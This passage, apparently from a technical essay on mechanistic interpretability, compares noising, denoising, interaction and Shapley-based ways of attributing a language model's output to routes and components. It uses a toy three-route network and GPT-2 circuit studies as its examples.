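The tree for the three-route network has three copies of the input: x1 for r1, x2 for r2 and x3 for r3. It also has two copies of H1. One reads x1 and feeds the output, and the other reads x3 and feeds H2. H2 therefore reads z = 3·x2 + x3 and still passes z on only if z exceeds 3.5. There are eight possible runs.

| x1 | x2 | x3 | z | H2 | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
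| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Y is x1 + 4 if x2 and x3 are both 1, and x1 otherwise. A route's noising effect is found by switching that route alone off in the clean run, and its denoising effect by switching it alone on in the corrupted run.

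| Route | Noising effect | Denoising effect | Path product |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1: X → H1 → Y | 5 − 4 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 |
| r2: X → H2 → Y | 5 − 1 = 4 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 3 |
| r3: X → H1 → H2 → Y | 5 − 1 = 4 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 9 | 1 | 5 |

The three methods give the same effect for r1, which does not involve the threshold, but different effects for the other two routes. H2 contributes 4 to the output only when r2 and r3 are both on. Switching off either one removes the whole 4, so the noising effects include it twice and add up to 9. The denoising effects omit it and add up to 1, because switching on either r2 or r3 alone adds nothing.

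The path products add up to the total effect of 5, but they do not predict the result of any of the experiments on r2 or r3. The product for r3 is 1, but switching r3 off lowers the output by 4. The product for r2 is 3, but switching r2 on does not raise the output.

A defender of the counterfactual view can accept sums of 9 and 1. The clean output would lose 4 if H2 stopped receiving H1's signal, and the corrupted output would gain nothing if that signal alone arrived. Both results are correct, but they answer separate questions, so they don't have to add up.

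A drawback of this defence is that "the effect through r3" has no single value until someone specifies the state of the other routes. "Only this route carries the change" can mean that only r3 changes from corrupted to clean, or that only r3 changes from clean to corrupted. In causal inference, *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) makes this choice explicit. It defines effects for four paths by switching them one after another, so each effect is defined with the earlier paths already switched, and these effects do add up to the total.

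A linear model would have made the choice unnecessary. If H2 always passed on whatever it received, the tree would compute:

Y = x1 + 3·x2 + x3

Switching r3 would change Y by 1 whatever x1 and x2 were. The noising effects of the three routes would be 1, 3 and 1, which add up to 5, and the denoising effects and path products would be the same. The three measures agree in any linear network, because its tree is a sum in which each copy of the input has its own term.

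Pearl proved that, in any model, the total effect of a change equals its indirect effect minus the direct effect of the *reverse* change. With H1 as the intermediate variable, the indirect effect of going from corrupted to clean is 1. The direct effect of going from clean to corrupted is −4, because turning X off while H1 stays on lowers Y from 5 to 1. The total effect is therefore 1 − (−4) = 5. In a linear model, reversing a change only flips the sign of its effect, so the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

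### Routes, edges and components

Patching a component, an edge or a route means switching different sets of routes.

| What one patches | Routes that switch | Example in the three-route network |
|---|---|---|
| A component | all routes through it | H2: r2 and r3 |
| An edge | all routes that use that connection | H2 → Y: r2 and r3 |
| A route | that route alone | r3 |

A component's score may be a poor guide to the scores of its routes. H2 has a denoising effect of 4, yet each of the two routes through it has a denoising effect of 0. Patching edges would separate the routes in this small network, because r1, r2 and r3 each have one edge that no other route uses. But in a transformer, an edge between two middle layers usually belongs to a great many routes.

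Researchers use the name "path patching" for interventions on different sets of paths. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines it as replacing the value on a single edge. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced the technique in a study of how GPT-2 small predicts which name completes a sentence. The researchers replaced the output of a "sender" head, froze all other heads at their clean values, and let the MLP layers recompute. They then recorded the resulting values of the chosen "receiver" components and inserted them into a final run. The score therefore covers the direct connection from sender to receiver and every indirect path through MLP layers. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) describes a stricter version that freezes everything off the tested path, so path-patching scores from different papers can measure different quantities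 even for the same pair of heads.

Longer chains need more care. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) names the components of each route and can patch two routes together, such as the direct route from an MLP layer to the logits and the route that passes through the next MLP layer first. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, traced a chain of three attention heads in a small transformer trained to combine symbols according to rules given in the prompt. They replaced all the other direct inputs to the last head's keys (the vectors that determine where it attends) with average values, and measured how often the head still attended to the right token.

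### Tests on induction heads and GPT-2

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the method to test claims that a given set of routes is enough. The routes named in the claim receive the clean input and the others receive a corrupted one. If the claim is right, the output should hardly change. Their score, the proportion explained, is 100% if the output never changes and 0% if it changes as much, on average, as when all the routes under study are corrupted.

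Their main test concerned induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 predicts "athan" with high probability. Elhage and colleagues had explained this with two attention heads. A previous-token head in an early layer marks each token with the identity of the token before it. An induction head in a later layer attends to a position whose mark matches the current token and copies the token there.

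The test model had two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers. One head in the first layer looked like a previous-token head, and two in the second layer looked like induction heads. The data were the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 web texts, and the corrupted input was another text drawn at random. The outcome was the model's loss on each token, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the correct next token. Corrupting all the routes through the two induction heads changed the loss by 0.702 per token on average, and this change defined zero on the scale.

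| Routes that keep the clean input | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| The textbook story only | 28.2% |
| Also routes through first-layer heads that attend to their own position | 48.6% |
| Also routes from the last few tokens, for matching longer sequences | 55.2% |
| Also routes that let one head favour tokens likely to repeat | 73.5% |

The textbook explanation thus accounted for little more than a quarter of what the induction heads did. The team found the last addition by looking at individual tokens on which the third version of its explanation failed. One head also raised the probability of words such as "Newport" simply because they had already appeared, which the team called parroting.

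The first row also shows that testing routes separately can be a poor guide to the result of testing them together. The textbook account restricts the routes into the induction heads' queries, keys and values. Imposing these restrictions one at a time lowered the score by 51, 47 and 36 percentage points, a total of 134, but imposing all three together lowered it by only 72. Interactions between the routes are one likely reason. Another is that the score uses absolute changes in loss, which need not add up even in a linear model.

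The GPT-2 experiments used prompts of the form "The organization estimates that 42-", which the model tends to continue with a somewhat larger number. For each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, the team corrupted all the routes through that head by substituting a different number, and measured how far the predicted probabilities moved. When they kept the clean input only for routes through two of the heads, they recovered 72.8% of the effect. With eight heads, they recovered 98.0%. They also ran the test on GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads.

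Both inputs were numbers, which made the test quite specific. Adding random noise to one head's input lowered the probability that the model would produce a number next from 88.1% to 82.5%, whereas substituting another number left it at 88.0%. The team guessed that this head detects that a number is present but not which one. However, these experiments tested components rather than individual routes, since each head's routes all switched together.

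This was early work on small models, and its score is limited by definition. It measures whether the chosen routes are sufficient, much as the denoising effect does. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among identical voters, where any set of routes that contains a majority scores perfectly, even though the remaining voters took part in the same way. The chosen routes can even outperform the whole model. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), a set of heads found by path patching in Google's Gemma-2-2B did so on one task, which suggests that some of the omitted heads pushed the output away from the correct answer.

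### A route-specific test from 2026

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, asked what information a particular set of routes carries. They trained three 10-layer transformers to take a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and produce the digit of N at position D in base B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the answer is 15. The models answered 99.83% of new problems correctly.

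The formula for the answer is ⌊N/B^D⌋ mod B, which suggests that a model might first compute B^D, then N/B^D, and so on. Darade and Thorat found evidence that seemed to support this when a linear probe, a simple regression on the model's activations, predicted N/B^D from the residual stream at the token for D with an R² of 0.96. This result alone does not show that the model uses N/B^D to compute the answer.

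To check, they patched only what the output positions read from the D token. They ran the model on a second problem, the donor, and saved the key and value vectors at the D token, which determine how strongly other positions attend to it and what they receive from it. They then reran the original problem, giving the donor's vectors to the output positions alone, at every layer. The D token's residual stream did not change, and all other positions still read its original vectors. If the output positions were reading N/B^D there, a donor with a different N should change the answer.

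| How the donor differs | Original answer | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only in N | 100% | 0% |
| Only in B | 100% | 0% |
| Only in D | 0% | 99.84% |

The routes from the D token to the output evidently carried D and nothing else that mattered. Patching only the layer that earlier tests had shown to be most sensitive produced the donor's answer in 67.63% of cases (43% to 81% across the three models), so the information about D reached the output through several layers.

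Ordinary patching of the D token would have been less informative, because it would also have changed what other positions read from it. But the experiment ran in the noising direction, with every other route intact, and in the three-route network a route could score 0 in one direction and 4 in the other. The zeros for N and B therefore show only that the output does not depend on those routes while other sources of N and B are available. The routes might still carry information if those sources failed.

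Darade and Thorat do have some evidence from the opposite kind of test. They searched for a small set of attention connections that could do the task alone, and found sets containing about a fifth of the candidate connections with which the model still answered 93.40% of problems correctly. In these sets, N, B and D reached the output positions by mostly separate routes and came together only there.

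## The view that interactions must be reported and not assigned

The route through H1 and H2 in the three-route network has a noising effect of 4 and a denoising effect of 0. The nested counterfactual view accepts both numbers because they answer different questions. A third view treats the gap between them as itself a result. Part of the output appears only when several routes carry the clean signal together, and on this view a researcher should report that part as an interaction and not credit it to any one route.

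Vaidyanathan and colleagues made this case for language models in June 2026, building on the work of the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who combined the study of mediation (effects that pass through an intermediate variable) and interaction (effects that depend on a combination of causes). The team's theorems and experiments concern components, so their implications for routes have to be worked out separately.

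### Four runs of the model

A component M and its bypass can each be clean or corrupted, which gives four runs. The results for H1 are as follows.

| State of H1 | State of the bypass | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Y(1, M(1)) = 5 |
| Clean | Corrupted | Y(0, M(1)) = 1 |
| Corrupted | Clean | Y(1, M(0)) = 0 |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | Y(0, M(0)) = 0 |

The noising effect compares the two runs with a clean bypass, and the denoising effect compares the two with a corrupted one. The interaction is the difference between these effects:

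interaction = [Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))] − [Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))]

For H1 this is (5 − 0) − (1 − 0) = 4. It follows that noising = denoising + interaction, here 5 = 1 + 4. Adding the direct effect, which is 0 for H1, accounts for the whole output:

total effect = denoising effect + direct effect + interaction = 1 + 0 + 4 = 5

Rearranging the same four terms gives the change in the *bypass's* effect when M goes from corrupted to clean, (5 − 1) − (0 − 0) = 4. The interaction therefore belongs to the bypass as much as to H1, which is the main reason for not assigning it to either.

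"Natural indirect effect" has two meanings because people assign the interaction anyway. They can add it to the component's side or to the bypass's side, and the two sides sum to the total effect in both cases. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* calls an effect "pure" if it excludes the interaction and "total" if it includes it.

| Quantity | Value for H1 | Names in the literature |
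|---|---|---|
| Denoising effect | 1 | pure indirect effect (VanderWeele); natural indirect effect (Pearl) |
| Denoising effect + interaction | 5 | total indirect effect; natural indirect effect (Vaidyanathan and colleagues) |
| Direct effect | 0 | pure direct effect; natural direct effect |
| Direct effect + interaction | 4 | total direct effect |

VanderWeele's best-known decomposition has four parts because it also splits the direct effect. The part that remains when M is held at a chosen reference level is the controlled direct effect, and the rest is a "reference interaction". Gao, Li and Luo (2022) point out in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* that the reference interaction is zero if M would have been at the reference level anyway. In patching, the natural reference is M's corrupted value, so the four parts reduce to the three above.

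### What an interaction can reveal

An effect can consist entirely of interaction. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates proteins in the body and then attacks a disease together with them. The drug works, but its direct effect is zero because it is useless without the activated proteins, and its indirect effect is zero because the proteins are useless without the drug. Deleting r1 from the three-route network produces the same pattern. H1 then has a denoising effect of 0 and a direct effect of 0, but the total effect is 4.

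Statisticians have often treated interaction terms as a nuisance that blurs the line between direct and indirect effects. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argued that these terms can describe a recognisable mechanism. In their example of pure mediation, radiation permanently damages the gonads, and the damage causes infertility even after the radiation stops. In their example of interaction, acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer only while the reflux persists, because it heals if the reflux stops. A doctor would want to know which of these a patient has, and could not learn this from a single figure for "the effect through the damage".

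### The interaction as curvature

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also worked out what determines the size of an interaction. A component and its bypass both add to the same residual stream. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output when the input goes from corrupted to clean, and δ_B the change in what the bypass delivers. If the corrupted stream is z, the four runs put the stream at z, z + δ_M, z + δ_B and z + δ_M + δ_B, which are the corners of a parallelogram. Everything after that point in the model is a single function Ψ from the stream to the output, so:

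interaction = Ψ(z + δ_M + δ_B) − Ψ(z + δ_M) − Ψ(z + δ_B) + Ψ(z)

The denoising effect adds up the slope of Ψ along one side of the parallelogram, and the noising effect adds it up along the opposite side. The two differ only if the slope changes on the way across. Integrating that change gives:

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram. Second derivatives measure curvature, or how quickly a slope changes. For example, suppose the stream is a single number, with Ψ(z) = z², δ_M = 1 and δ_B = 3. The second derivative is 2 everywhere, so the formula gives 2 × 1 × 3 = 6. The four runs, starting from z = 0, give the same result, 16 − 1 − 9 + 0 = 6.

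The formula implies an upper limit:

|interaction| ≤ (length of δ_M) × (length of δ_B) × (greatest curvature on the parallelogram)

The interaction is zero if the change of input leaves either the component or its bypass unchanged. It is also zero, however large the changes are, if the effects of changing the two add, as they do when the rest of the model is linear over the parallelogram. For example, the three-route network outputs H1 + H2, so nothing after H2 is nonlinear, and H2's noising and denoising effects are both 4.

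The derivative version requires Ψ to be smooth. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that each operation in a standard transformer is smooth, but the threshold in the three-route network is a jump and has no second derivative. Therefore, only the version with four runs applies to H1. This is also true for an attribution graph, because a transcoder feature can cross its threshold.

The upper limit helps explain why Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects nearly summed to the total effect. Their prompts differed by one word, so both displacements were small. In a more direct test, Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched activations of six GPT-2 heads from their clean to their corrupted values, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

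### How far the two directions disagree

To see how much this matters in practice, the team scored every attention head in a model by noising and by denoising, then calculated the rank correlation between the two lists. A value of 1 means both methods rank the heads identically, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

The tasks included subject–verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt changes one word from singular to plural. In the greater-than task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and the corrupted prompt replaces 32 with 01. Another was indirect object identification, the name-completion task from *Interpretability in the Wild*. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". The corrupted prompt either swaps the two names or uses a different name in each of the three positions.

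| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, three new names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object, three new names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The closest prompts give the best agreement, which fits the curvature result. The two rows for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small are especially useful because only the corrupted prompt differs between them. An interaction therefore depends on the prompts being compared as well as on the model.

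I would not read too much into the lowest values by themselves.

In GPT-2 small, the heads near the top of the list change places. These are the changes that matter, because most heads have effects close to zero on any given task, and small fluctuations can reorder them without moving any important head.

Interactions are much rarer in the artificial models that researchers use to test circuit-finding methods. Tracr compiles a human-written program into transformer weights, so the correct circuit is known in advance. In 99 of the 129 Tracr programs in a standard benchmark, every interaction was below 0.00001. In the other 30, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching had any effect. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so most contributions add. A method can therefore do well on such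 a benchmark without having to handle interactions.

### Attention heads in GPT-2

The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 heads. Earlier researchers had worked out their roles partly by disabling whole groups of heads at once. Name movers copy the correct name to the output. Other heads detect that a name has occurred twice, and S-inhibition heads use this to steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Negative name movers push towards the wrong name.

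Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 144 of the model's heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts, using three new names in the corrupted prompt. The effects below are measured in logit difference. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, and ranks run from 1 to 144.

| Head | Role | Denoising (rank) | Noising (rank) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | +2.575 (1) | +0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | name mover | +1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
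| L5H5 | induction, detects repetition | +0.020 (19) | +1.082 (2) | +1.062 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.214 (1) | +1.236 |
| L10H7 | negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | +0.365 |

The table shows three patterns. Name movers have negative interactions. Restoring L9H9 in a corrupted run helps a great deal, but corrupting it in a clean run does little damage. The effect of L9H6 even changes sign. It is the second most helpful head by denoising, but a researcher who used noising alone would class it as one of the most harmful. Heads that detect or act on repetition have almost no denoising effect and a large positive interaction, because their signal is useful only when other heads are also working on the clean prompt. Negative name movers are harmful by both measures, but less so in a clean run.

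Each direction therefore misses a different part of the circuit. The researchers who first described the circuit identified four backup heads that behave like name movers. These rank between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising. Noising puts all nine repetition detectors in the top 26, whereas denoising puts only L5H5 there.

These are averages, however. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts was larger than the magnitude of its mean. An attribution graph describes a single prompt, and a head may not follow its group's pattern on that prompt.

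### Interactions within a set of components

Researchers usually disable components in sets, and the components in a set can also interact with one another. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that the noising effect of a set is the sum of its members' noising effects plus one cross-interaction for every subset of two or more members. For two components A and B:

noising effect of A and B together = noising effect of A + noising effect of B + cross-interaction

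In the three-route network, noising H1 lowers the output by 5, noising H2 lowers it by 4, and noising both lowers it by 5. The cross-interaction is −4 because noising H2 has no further effect once H1 is noised. A negative value means that each component matters less without the other, and a positive value means that it matters more. These signs are the reverse of those in the single-component formula, where a positive value meant that the component and its bypass depended on each other.

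On the greater-than task, disabling one early MLP layer of GPT-2 small lowered the score by 0.374, and disabling another lowered it by 0.517. Disabling both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects, so each layer partly compensates when the other is disabled.

A set of n components has 2ⁿ − n − 1 cross-interactions. A pair has one, ten heads have 1,013, and the 26 heads of the circuit have about 67 million.

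Treating the circuit's 26 heads as one unit and the other 118 heads as another leaves only one interaction term, and it is large. Noising the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75 on average, while noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Noising the circuit alone caused the larger drop on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. Noising the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was disabled. No single number can describe these heads' contribution, because they help the model in the first case and push it towards the wrong name in the second.

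### Redundancy and synergy

A single signed interaction may still combine two different things. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three random bits and an output that is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Any one or two of the bits give no information about the output, but all three determine it. Some standard pairwise scores are zero for every pair here, and others are plus or minus a quarter, although no pair has any effect of its own.

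They proposed reporting three numbers for each component and tested the idea on ten heads from the indirect object circuit. Ten heads have only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, so the model can be run with each subset intact and the remaining heads' outputs replaced with averages. Each head then has 512 possible gains, one for each subset of the other nine.

- Uniqueness is the smallest gain from restoring the head.
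- Redundancy is the gain with the other nine disabled, minus the smallest gain.
- Synergy is the largest gain, minus the gain with the other nine disabled.

Restoring the name mover L10H0 on its own lowered the logit difference by 0.235, but restoring it in the best setting raised the difference by 0.783, a synergy of 1.018. Restoring L9H6 raised the difference by 0.153 on its own and lowered it by 1.214 in the worst setting, a redundancy of 1.368. The term "redundancy" understates this effect, because restoring a head that others merely duplicate would leave the logit difference unchanged.

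For each pair of heads, Aghilar and colleagues recorded the strongest synergy and the strongest redundancy found in any setting of the other eight heads. The induction head and the S-inhibition heads were almost purely synergistic (synergy 0.383, redundancy 0.003), whereas the induction head and the duplicate-token head, which both detect repetition, were purely redundant (synergy 0, redundancy 0.226). Between the induction head and the name movers, synergy averaged 0.201 and redundancy 0.203, so a score that subtracted one from the other would have been close to zero. The paper also describes heads with the same role as mainly redundant, but pairs of name movers averaged more synergy (0.272) than redundancy (0.165).

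Because these scores use the most extreme setting, they depend heavily on which heads are in the analysis. Extending the analysis from ten heads to 26 raised the synergy of L9H9 from 0.586 to 2.560.

The words used to describe interactions can also mislead. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, disabled features in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells. On average, the effect of disabling two related features together was 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects, and for three features it was 0.59 times the sum. The joint effect exceeded the sum in only 7 of 5,000 cases. Kendiukhov concludes that the features are redundant and that the model contains no logic requiring several of them at once.

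But a component that needs two inputs produces the same result. In the three-route network, switching off r2 lowers the output by 4, switching off r3 lowers it by 4, and switching off both also lowers it by 4. The joint effect is therefore 0.5 times the sum of the separate effects, even though H2 needs both routes. True duplicates would give a joint effect larger than the sum, because removing one would have little effect until the other was gone too. A joint effect smaller than the sum suggests redundancy when one adds components to a corrupted run, and mutual dependence when one removes them from a clean run. The Geneformer result may have other causes, but it does not rule out features that work only together.

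### From components to routes

The arithmetic carries over to routes without change. The theorem about sets needs only a collection of switches and an output for every combination of them, and the tree of the three-route network has both. With x1, x2 and x3 as the switches for the three routes, its eight runs reduce to one formula:

Y = x1 + 4·x2·x3

On the third view, we should credit 1 of the output of 5 to r1, the other 4 to r2 and r3 jointly, and nothing to either r2 or r3 alone.

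The interaction scores of components do not apply to the routes through them. H1 has an interaction of 4 with its bypass, but two routes pass through H1, and we cannot tell from the score that r3 is involved and r1 is not. H2 has an interaction of 0 even though the two routes through it interact strongly, because patching H2 switches both routes together and their joint term becomes part of H2's own effect. A component can therefore have an interaction of 0 even when no route through it has a separable effect, so we cannot infer from the scores of the GPT-2 heads which routes interact.

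The curvature formula also needs changes, because it depends on a component and its bypass adding to one stream at one point. Two routes may instead meet inside an attention head, with one affecting where the head attends and the other affecting what it copies. A formula with second derivatives is still possible, but the derivatives would have to cover everything from the earliest point where the routes differ.

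Epidemiologists have partly extended VanderWeele's decomposition in this direction. Gao and colleagues studied how alcohol raises blood pressure through body mass and a liver enzyme, where body mass also affects the enzyme. This causal structure is the same as the three-route network's, with an added direct link from input to output. Their decomposition has ten parts, of which only two are nonzero in the three-route network: a pure effect of 1 for H1, and an interaction of 4 between H1 and H2. These numbers match those for the routes, but "between H1 and H2" is a less exact label, because H1 and H2 add at the output. The interaction arises inside H2, between what it receives from X and what it receives from H1.

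Gao and colleagues left out all terms in which the first mediator is a recanting witness, because patient data cannot determine them. These terms would isolate r3, and the tree can compute them in a neural network.

### Whether a list of interactions explains anything

One objection is that a list of interactions is not an explanation. With n routes there are 2ⁿ runs, and the full decomposition also has 2ⁿ terms, so it contains the same information as the table of results and is no shorter. Even GPT-2 small has too many routes for anyone to write the list down.

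A complete report can be short. In the three-route network, five of the seven possible terms are zero, and the other two fully account for the output. It is much less clear whether real models are this sparse. When Aghilar and colleagues examined 26 heads, 204 of the 325 pairs were more synergistic than redundant and the other 121 were more redundant than synergistic, although many of these differences may be small.

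Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend the interaction as a diagnostic and do not propose the full list. They accept that exact methods are intractable for current models, and describe measuring interactions as "not an escape hatch from combinatorial search". A large value indicates that a component's score depends on the rest of the model, and shows where a search over combinations might be worthwhile. Grouping components by function would shorten that search. For example, the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit fall into seven groups, which reduces the number of combinations from 67 million to 128. The diagnostic requires only one more patched run per component than noising alone.

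The interaction is more useful for warning that a head's effect depends on the rest of the model than for ruling this out. Head L11H2, one of the backup heads, has an interaction of 0.002 and lowers the logit difference by 0.36 when measured in either direction. But when the team disabled the three name movers, the same head raised the logit difference by 0.24. The interaction compares only two states of the rest of the model, all clean and all corrupted, and the head's behaviour changed in a state between them.

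## The view that a fixed rule should divide the total effect among routes

The interaction view assigns 4 of the three-route network's output of 5 to r2 and r3 jointly. But to say what share of an answer came through each route, a researcher needs one number per route, and the numbers must add up to the total effect. On the fourth view, the researcher can get such numbers by choosing a rule for dividing joint effects before seeing the results.

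Scores that don't sum to the total effect are misleading when converted to percentages. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* notes that an earlier study reported each path's denoising effect as a proportion of the sum of those effects, which is generally not the total effect. In the three-route network, the denoising effects are 1, 0 and 0, so this calculation would give r1 100% of the credit, although r1 contributes only 1 to the total effect of 5.

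### Switching on one route at a time

Sequential decomposition is the simplest rule that divides the total effect exactly. It starts from the corrupted run, switches the routes to the clean input one at a time, and credits each route with the resulting change in output. The credits must sum to the total effect because each step begins where the previous one ended.

| Order | r1 | r2 | r3 |
|---|---|---|---|
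| r1, r2, r3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| r1, r3, r2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| r2, r1, r3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| r2, r3, r1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| r3, r1, r2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| r3, r2, r1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| *Average of the six orders* | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| *Path products* | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The joint effect of 4 goes to whichever of r2 and r3 comes later in the order. The n routes can be ordered in n! ways, and each order gives a valid decomposition.

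Epidemiologists have counted the possible decompositions for two mediators, the first of which affects the second. This setup has four paths, including the direct one. Each path's effect has eight versions, one for each combination of states of the other three paths, so there are 8⁴ = 4,096 ways to pick one version per path. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* shows that exactly 24 of these decompose the total effect, one for each of the 4! orders in which the paths can be switched. A third mediator affected by the first two would give eight paths and 8! = 40,320 orders.

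The order matters only when the routes interact. In the same paper's data on 1,275 Russian men, heavy drinking raised systolic blood pressure by an estimated 7.63 mmHg. The effect through a liver enzyme alone ranged from 2.85 to 3.10 across its eight versions, and the direct effect from 5.07 to 5.25, so any of the 24 decompositions would have supported the same conclusion. In the three-route network, by contrast, changing the order moves r3's share of the output from 0% to 80%.

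Sometimes there is a reason to prefer certain orders. When doctors compare a new treatment with a standard one, it is natural to measure a path's effect with the other paths as they would be under the standard treatment. Putting the path of greatest interest first then reduces the 24 orders to six. With language models, there is rarely such a default, since a prompt about Oakland is no more standard than one about Dallas. The remaining option is to average over all the orders, which the paper also proposes. With one mediator, the averages are the effects that a particular randomised experiment would show. The paper reports no known similar interpretation for two or more mediators.

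### The Shapley value

Game theorists already had a name for this average. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the payoff of a joint venture among its players, now called the Shapley value. Here the players are routes, and the payoff v(S) is the gain in output when the routes in a set S carry the clean input and the others carry the corrupted one. The credit for route i is:

credit of i = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

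Here |S| is the number of routes in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the routes in S come before i, and the second is what i adds at that point.

The main argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule satisfying four conditions, or axioms. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*, build on the same axioms, which for routes amount to the following:

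- *Efficiency:* the credits add up to the total effect.
- *Linearity:* if the output is a weighted sum of two quantities, each route's credit is the same weighted sum of its credits for the two.
- *Dummy:* a route that never changes the output, whichever other routes are on, receives nothing.
- *Symmetry:* two routes that make the same difference in every context receive the same credit.

The output of the three-route network is x1 + 4·x2·x3. Linearity lets us treat the two terms separately. In the first term, r2 and r3 are dummies, so r1 receives 1. In the second, r1 is a dummy, so r2 and r3 share the 4 by efficiency and receive 2 each by symmetry. The same reasoning applies to any network, so the Shapley value always splits an interaction equally among the routes that take part in it.

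The equal split therefore comes from symmetry. A rule that always gave the 4 to r3 would satisfy the other three axioms.

r2 receives 2 even though it does nothing alone, because it adds 4 when r3 is on. Under the dummy axiom, a route gets zero credit only if it does nothing in *every* context. Crediting routes only for what they do alone would leave the 4 unassigned, which would violate efficiency.

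Recent work applies the Shapley value to small groups of components. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides an attention head's importance among its queries, keys and values. Each can be clean or corrupted, so there are only eight combinations. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) considers the 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2, which have 4,096 subsets. To save computation, it keeps only the effects of single heads and the interactions of pairs, and splits each pair's interaction equally between the two heads. Because it drops the larger interactions, the credits may not add up to the total.

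### Credit for edges

Dividing credit among routes raises a further problem because routes share edges. Wang and colleagues addressed this problem in 2020 for a different kind of graph, which shows how a prediction model's inputs affect one another. In their example, the season affects rain and sprinkler use, both of which wet the pavement, and a model predicts whether the pavement is slippery. Some Shapley-based methods give the season no credit because it acts only indirectly, while others give it all the credit because everything else depends on it.

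Wang and colleagues assign credit to the edges instead. For any cut that separates the source of the graph from its output, the credits of the edges it crosses must add up to the total effect. They also require that an edge crossed by several cuts receive the same credit in each, which they call boundary consistency.

To meet this requirement, their method, Shapley Flow, averages over only some of the orders. Once a node has a new value, it must pass that value along all its outgoing edges before the update moves elsewhere in the graph. In the three-route network this rules out the two orders that put r2 between r1 and r3, because H1 would then have updated one of its readers but not the other. The remaining four orders still average to 1, 2 and 2. An edge's credit is the sum over the routes that use it:

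| Edge | Routes | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| X → H1 | r1, r3 | 3 |
| X → H2 | r2 | 2 |
| H1 → Y | r1 | 1 |
| H1 → H2 | r3 | 2 |
| H2 → Y | r2, r3 | 4 |

The credit entering each component equals the credit leaving it. H1, for example, receives 3 and passes on 1 and 2.

The two averages can differ. Suppose the output were 4 if all three routes were on and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value would give each route 4/3. Shapley Flow would give 2 to r2 and 1 each to r1 and r3, because r2 leaves the input by its own edge while the other two share one. So anyone who wants an equal split must still decide whether to split among routes or among branches. Splitting among branches has the advantage that drawing part of the graph in more detail doesn't change the credits upstream of it.

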